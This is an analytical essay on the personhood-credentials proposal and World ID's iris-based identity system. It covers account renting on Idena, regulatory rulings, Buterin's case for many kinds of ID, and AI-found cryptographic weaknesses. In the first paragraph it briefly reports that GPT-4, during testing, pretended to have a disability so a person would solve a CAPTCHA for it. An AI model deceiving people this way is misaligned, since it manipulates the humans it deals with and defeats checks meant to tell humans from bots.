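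This is a good answer to the alternative, but not to Gilliard's objection. Even if AI companies were careful, credentials might still help with a remaining problem, but that wouldn't settle who should bear the burden. Under the proposal, users have to run an errand to enrol and look after a credential, and those who decline might face suspicion. Adler and colleagues suggest that governments consider subsidies for enrolment, which taxpayers would partly fund. In their five recommendations, they don't ask AI developers to fund the credentials or hold back a product. Yet the paper itself reports that testers found GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had pretended to have a disability so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. One could support the credentials and still think that the companies whose products make them necessary should pay for them.

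### Altman's two companies

White made the best-known version of the conflict-of-interest charge in her 2023 essay about Worldcoin, thirteen months before the paper came out. She wrote that Altman was selling "the antidote to the poison he is, coincidentally, also selling". To extend the charge to the paper, a critic must add that OpenAI employees helped write it and that Altman stood to gain if the idea caught on.

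Altman says he foresaw the problem. At a launch event described by TIME, he said that "we needed some way for identifying, authenticating humans in the age of AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. White doubted this account because Worldcoin's public justification had changed from redistributing wealth to bringing people into cryptocurrency and then, once AI was fashionable, to telling humans from machines. Her history of the marketing may well be right, but in TIME's account of the company's founding, Altman raised the AI problem with Blania from the start.

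Whether or not he was sincere, someone who helps cause a problem can be right about how to solve it. Closing OpenAI would not have removed the open-weights models that other companies had released, and bot farms existed before any of them. The conflict of interest matters more for how far readers can trust the paper. An author with a stake in the remedy has a reason to overstate the danger and pass over cheaper fixes. Because the paper's case rests on a forecast, readers have good reason to want people with no such stake to test that forecast.

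### Renting out a verified identity

Futurism called it "inevitable" that many people would sell their credentials to spammers. Adler and colleagues also expected some sales, but they argued that limiting each person to one credential per issuer would keep sales down, because there would be fewer credentials to buy and people would be reluctant to part with their only one. That reluctance depends on how much the credential is worth to its holder, and someone who uses none of the services that require it gives up very little by selling it.

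Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman had already reported evidence on this in June 2024. Their paper, *Compressed to 0*, follows Idena, a blockchain that aimed to give each person one vote and one share of the rewards, from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Adler and colleagues cite the paper, but only for the size of Idena's membership.

Idena checked that its users were human with puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of pictures made by another member and shown in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Everyone had to solve six puzzles within two minutes, at the same moment worldwide, so hardly anyone could pass for two accounts. Users had to repeat the test every one to three weeks or gradually lose their status. To discourage people from selling accounts, Idena locked up a fifth of each account's earnings. Whoever held the account's secret key could withdraw this money,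 which also cancelled the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key and empty the account after being paid, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

According to the study, these defences worked. Bots failed the puzzles throughout the period, and the locked money undermined the trade in accounts. Account renting grew instead. Organisers whom the study calls "puppeteers" recruited real people to pass the test at each session and, at best, paid them for it. The organisers got the keys and ran the accounts. An account earned only about $2 to $14 each round for half an hour's work, but that was enough to make the business worthwhile. Twenty-three entities, under 0.6% of the total, controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards by May 2022. Three of them held about 19% of the accounts.

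Mikhail Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Paula Berman both held Idena tokens, while Puja Ohlhaver, their co-author on the study, had no financial interest. Token holders have little reason to invent a failure, but Idena had already moved to a new design, and a bad result for the old one helped justify the change.

The result is awkward for the proposal because Idena already had regular checks on the original holder, one of the safeguards that Adler and colleagues call for. These checks stop a buyer who never sees the seller again, but they don't stop a seller who returns for each check and then hands over the account.

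An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts on the three-issuer forum from the earlier example needs 3,334 people. If each lent out their credentials for what an Idena account earned in a round, the attacker would pay about $6,700 to $46,700 in total. That is far more than 10,000 bot accounts would cost on an unprotected site, and enough to deter many spammers but not a government or a well-funded campaign.

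World ID resembles Idena in some ways and differs in others. An iris scan is much better than a puzzle at showing that someone has not enrolled before, but it does not prevent renting, because each rented account belongs to a real person who enrolled once. World also gave its users tokens, so organisers had a similar reason to collect accounts. But each recruit had to go to an Orb, whereas Idena's members could take the test at home. Idena's organisers also relied on rewards and votes within a network of several thousand people, so its figures are no guide to how concentrated a system of millions would become.

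World was more exposed than Idena to outright sales of accounts. White reported in 2023 that a black market in World accounts had appeared in Cambodia, Nigeria and elsewhere. People took money to have their eyes scanned and then transferred the account to a buyer, often in China, where Worldcoin was restricted. At that time Worldcoin did not check after sign-up whether an ID was still with the person who had registered it, and that person could not recover an account that somebody else controlled. A buyer could therefore pay once, whereas a buyer on Idena needed the seller's cooperation every few weeks. White does not say how many accounts were sold. Some buyers may have had no plans to run fake people and wanted only the free tokens or access to an app that they could not get at home.

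## World ID and the proposal in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 World was making much the same argument as Adler and colleagues. In March 2026 it published a white paper, *Private Proof of Human*. According to Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, World warned that without proof of humanity the internet faced mass disinformation, election manipulation, fraud and more invasive tracking. It also wanted websites to recognize AI agents that act for a real person instead of blocking them as bots. Adler and colleagues had illustrated the same use with the haggling agents on TradeHub.

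World disagreed with the 2024 proposal about who could issue the credentials. The proposal suggested building on passports and driving licences, but World argued that neither government IDs nor Apple's Face ID would do. There are good reasons not to rely on documents, which many people lack. But World also had a commercial reason to reject them, because a free government credential would compete with its own.

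World denied that its system would centralize power, arguing that bots give extra influence to whoever can afford them and that limiting participation to humans removes this advantage. Biometric Update objected to the company itself, accusing it of "a desire to rule the world". Both could be right. Admitting each person to a forum only once may make influence among its members more equal, but the company that decides who counts as a person gains power over all of them.

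In June 2026 Biometric Update reported that World had left its older goal of a global currency out of a new programme called "The Simple Plan". In it, the company said it had founded World to provide infrastructure for the changes AI would bring.

### Announced products and actual use

At the end of 2025 World reported nearly 38 million users, of whom 17,827,388 had verified themselves at an Orb, as Larkin and DiResta (2026) note in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials*. The verified total was about three times the 6 million sign-ups of July 2024. In April 2026 it was still just under 18 million, less than 2% of the billion people World had aimed to verify, according to a Business Insider report relayed in InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). Growth seems to have slowed sharply, unless the company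 was repeating an old figure. Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June 2026. Its chief information security officer and its head of legal and privacy matters had recently left.

World was more successful at signing up companies. In April 2026 it announced partnerships with Tinder, Zoom, Docusign, Okta, Shopify and Vercel. On Tinder, people who have visited an Orb can get a badge on their profile.

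In October the company presented a package for banks that combined its World ID app, a Zoom feature and AgentKit, its software for linking AI agents to verified humans. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reported that the Zoom feature became generally available at the same time. Customers can therefore buy it, but its availability doesn't show how many calls use it. The app was available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, although users still had to find an Orb to get the strongest of its three kinds of proof.

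Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, named Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck among the firms adopting the technology. They planned to keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. Bain Capital also had a financial interest in World, since its cryptocurrency arm had bought World's tokens the year before.

The Zoom feature also confirms who a participant is, which a personhood credential is supposed to leave out. The participant looks into their phone's camera, the app compares the picture with the record from the Orb, and a blue badge shows the others on the call that this is a human and the person they claim to be. A bank that fears a deepfake of its finance director needs this check, so success with banks would not show that there is much demand for anonymous proof of personhood.

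### World ID against the paper's requirements

Other researchers soon treated World ID as an example of what the 2024 paper had proposed. Ide and Sharma called it a system based on personhood credentials. DiResta and CJ Larkin listed it among the key participants in the "personhood credential" field. The term also spread to cryptography, where Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* for credentials from trusted authorities that attest to a person's uniqueness.

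Adler and colleagues had declined to judge whether World ID met their requirements. The verdicts in the following table come from an independent reading of the system's design, not from them or World. The last two rows cover a preference and a warning that appear in the paper but are not part of its definition.

| What the paper asks for | World ID | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At most one credential per person | Compares each new iris with all earlier ones | Strong, and stricter than necessary because it applies worldwide |
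| Expiry, or repeated checks on the holder | A face check for uses such as Zoom calls | Partial |
| Little stored data | No name required, but several parties hold pieces of each iris code | Disputed |
| No linking across services | A different number for each app | Strong, as far as the numbers go |
| Several issuers | One issuer of Orb-based IDs | Depends on what else a website accepts |
| Caution about tokens | Free tokens for people who enrol | Concern remains |

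The face check addresses the trade in accounts that White described in 2023. Someone who buys an account will fail the check, as long as the service asks for it and the camera can detect a fake. The check is much less effective against renting, as Idena's experience showed.

World also lets users add a passport to their World ID. This gives a website a second kind of evidence, but it doesn't give users a second issuer in the paper's sense, because someone who distrusts World would still have to use World's system. That person is better off if the website also accepts a credential from their government.

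World's token, WLD, still matters to the business, although the currency is no longer part of the pitch. When World launched in the United States in April 2025, people received WLD for scanning their eyes (Weiss, 2025, *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*). In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling WLD to investors led by Pantera Capital (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

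### Deletion, payment and consent

In December 2024, the Bavarian data protection authority, which oversees World's European operations, issued an order in the dispute over stored data. It required the company to let users delete their iris data in line with EU law and to erase some of the data it had already collected. World appealed, arguing that the split iris codes were anonymous, in which case the right to deletion would not apply to them.

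World's uniqueness check depends on keeping those codes. Suppose a forum bans Amina and she then has her iris code erased. The system can no longer recognize her eyes, so she can enrol again with a new secret, and the forum will receive a new nullifier and let her in. Adler and colleagues suggested a right to deletion without resolving this conflict. Expiry dates would ease it. If every World ID expired after a year, the operators could then delete the iris code behind it, but millions of people would have to visit an Orb every year.

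In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from offering cryptocurrency for iris scans because the money could interfere with free consent, especially among people in need. It upheld the ban that March. Kenya's High Court took a similar view of consent in May 2025 and ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya. The blogger anderl100, in *One Human, Once*, puts the number of people affected at over 300,000. Colombia later ordered World to close permanently, according to Larkin and DiResta.

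Under the 2024 proposal, any issuer that uses biometrics to detect repeat applicants will face the question about deletion raised in these decisions. An issuer can more easily avoid the trouble over payment by not paying people to enrol, though it may then struggle to attract them.

World's public replies have mostly been about trust and technology. At a 2025 conference of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Altman said people need time to become comfortable with new technology. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, told Fortune that users did not have to give the company their photo and that "Everything is open source and auditable". Neither reply addresses the Brazilian objection, which does not depend on the quality of the code.

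### Buterin's case for many kinds of ID

Buterin made a different criticism, which would apply even if World had no privacy failures or trouble with regulators. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he argued that the danger lies in giving each person exactly one ID, whether it comes from an iris or a passport, and that zero-knowledge proofs do not remove this danger.

His first point is that many people stay pseudonymous by having one account under their usual identity and another that their employer or family does not know about. They can do this because an average person can easily get about five Google accounts. If websites require a one-per-person ID and allow only one account for each, people can no longer keep the second account. The forum still doesn't know Amina's name, but everything she does there is now under a single profile, and one careless post could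 connect all of it to her.

The cryptography would allow a gentler arrangement. A forum could give each person five slots and compute a separate nullifier for each:

N₁ = H(secret, forum, 1), N₂ = H(secret, forum, 2), and so on up to 5.

The forum could not tell whether any two of these belonged to the same person. But Buterin expects most applications to choose what suits their business, usually one identifier per user.

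His second point is that a government or employer could force Amina to hand over her secret and then use it, as a thief could, to find all her accounts. Giving her five IDs would not help much if everyone knew each person had five, because the government could demand all of them. Designers could make each nullifier depend on a second secret held by the service, so that Amina could not reveal the nullifier on her own. This would make coercion harder, though still possible, and the service would have to stay online to take part.

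Buterin doesn't want unlimited free accounts either, and he thinks charging a flat price for them gives too much power to the rich. In his example, one user has ten times the resources of another and so can buy ten times as many votes. Each vote is also worth ten times as much to the richer user, who has ten times as much at stake. The richer user therefore gains 100 times as much from voting. More generally, if N identities bring a benefit proportional to N², the price should rise at the same rate:

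cost of N identities = c × N²

If c is $1, the first account costs $1 and a second account for a private hobby costs $3 more, while 1,000 accounts cost $1 million in total. At a flat price of $1 each, 1,000 accounts would cost $1,000.

A website cannot easily charge such prices, because it would have to know which accounts belong to the same person. Buterin thinks a mixture of ID systems comes close to the same effect, because most people have some forms of ID but not all, and each additional one takes more effort to get. Nobody can be sure how many IDs a person has, so a coercer does not know when to stop asking for more. If one system wrongly rejects someone, that person can also use another.

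Buterin's argument supports Adler and colleagues' preference for several issuers, but for a different reason. They mainly wanted to give users a choice while keeping the number of accounts per person low. Buterin also wants that number to be uncertain. If three issuers each enrolled everybody, the number would be low enough for the paper's purposes, but it would be known, and people would be just as exposed to coercion.

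The argument is weaker against an attacker who hires other people. A thousand people who each rent out one ID will charge roughly a thousand times as much as one person, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of IDs rather than its square. Mixing ID systems makes it harder for one person to collect many identities, but it does not stop people from renting out their IDs, which was the problem Idena had.

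Buterin's warning about World is that the benefits of having many kinds of ID disappear if one of them gets close to 100% of the market and websites can demand it alone. World has verified 18 million people, which is far from that share worldwide. But a single bank or dating app could leave its own users with no alternative much sooner by accepting only World ID.

### Rival issuers and what users wanted

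Larkin and DiResta's survey gives some idea of how varied the market was in early 2026. The figures come mostly from the issuers.

| System | Evidence it relies on | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| ID.me | Government ID and a face photo or video | Over 157 million users |
| World ID | Iris scan | 17.8 million verified people |
| Humanity Protocol | Palm print and veins | Over 8 million IDs, but about 1 million verified people |
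| iDen2 | Government ID and a selfie | 800,000 holders |
| BrightID | Video calls and social connections | 32,447 on its largest app |
| Proof of Humanity | Video and vouching | Over 20,000 people |

World is the largest of the systems that do not require an identity document, but ID.me is almost nine times its size. American government agencies use ID.me, so people have a practical reason to join. It stores documents and biometrics in a central database and passes on details such as a name or date of birth when a service requests them, so it falls well short of the paper's privacy requirement. Judging by ID.me's size, people seem willing to accept a less private system if they need it to deal with the tax office.

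Sign-ups are a poor measure of how many people these systems have verified. Humanity Protocol's founder, Terence Kwok, admitted in a leaked recording that many of its IDs belonged to bots. World reports 38 million users, more than twice the number of people it says have visited an Orb.

States are the other main source of competition. Larkin and DiResta's earlier survey of seven national systems found that people often join because they need the ID for essential services. They singled out Estonia, where citizens can look up who has accessed their data and why. According to Biometric Update, Phil Windley, an American digital identity specialist, argues that private companies cannot supply the legal foundation for such systems. He wants states to endorse a digital identity that people hold themselves and use to collect credentials from universities, employers and others. His model gives people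 clearer rights when something goes wrong, but it does little for those who fear their own government.

Ide and Sharma are among the few researchers who have asked potential users about these choices. Before their 23 interviews, they compared existing systems, including World ID, by reading documentation and app store reviews and trying to sign up.

Participants were wary of personhood credentials, partly because they did not know the risks of a new technology. Their willingness to enrol depended on the data they would have to hand over and on the service, with different standards for finance, health and government. They thought the credentials could make some services fairer, such as gaming and survey sites where fake users crowd out real ones. They disagreed on whether a government or a company should issue the credentials, and on whether to enrol in person or remotely. Suggestions included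 government supervision of issuers and common standards agreed between governments and industry.

A study this small can reveal concerns that designers have missed, but not how common they are. Still, the range of answers fits the case for several issuers better than World's hope that one method will suit everybody.

### AI and the cryptography

Adler and colleagues had assumed that AI could not break strong cryptography, but that assumption looked much less safe by December 2026. In a joint statement (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

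The attacks that Anthropic had already published do not threaten World ID. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The unpublished weaknesses are harder to assess. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of sensitive American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It also told them to list where they used certain older methods. These included most elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind much of today's encryption, and "pairing-based cryptography", which builds on such curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In *Why the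 NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the agency had recommended the same alternatives before. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advised people to assume that the problem covered both elliptic curves and RSA, another widely used method.

The disagreement matters to World because Semaphore, the protocol it adopted in 2022, used pairing-based proofs on a curve of about 254 bits. Anyone who could break that curve could forge proofs of being on the list for any number of invented people, without visiting an Orb. Amina's past activity would be safer, because the proofs hide her secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, and her nullifiers come from a hash function that a break in the curve would not affect.

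Her iris code might be at greater risk. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later. If somebody recorded the pieces of her code as they were sent to the different parties, and later broke the encryption on each connection, they could reassemble the code.

Government credentials have a similar weakness, because passports and digital driving licences also commonly use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. A forger who broke those could create credentials for nonexistent citizens as easily as for nonexistent World ID users. The post-quantum standards include replacements for signatures but not for zero-knowledge proofs. Designers can build such proofs from hash functions alone, but the proofs are usually much larger, and websites would have to update their software to check them.
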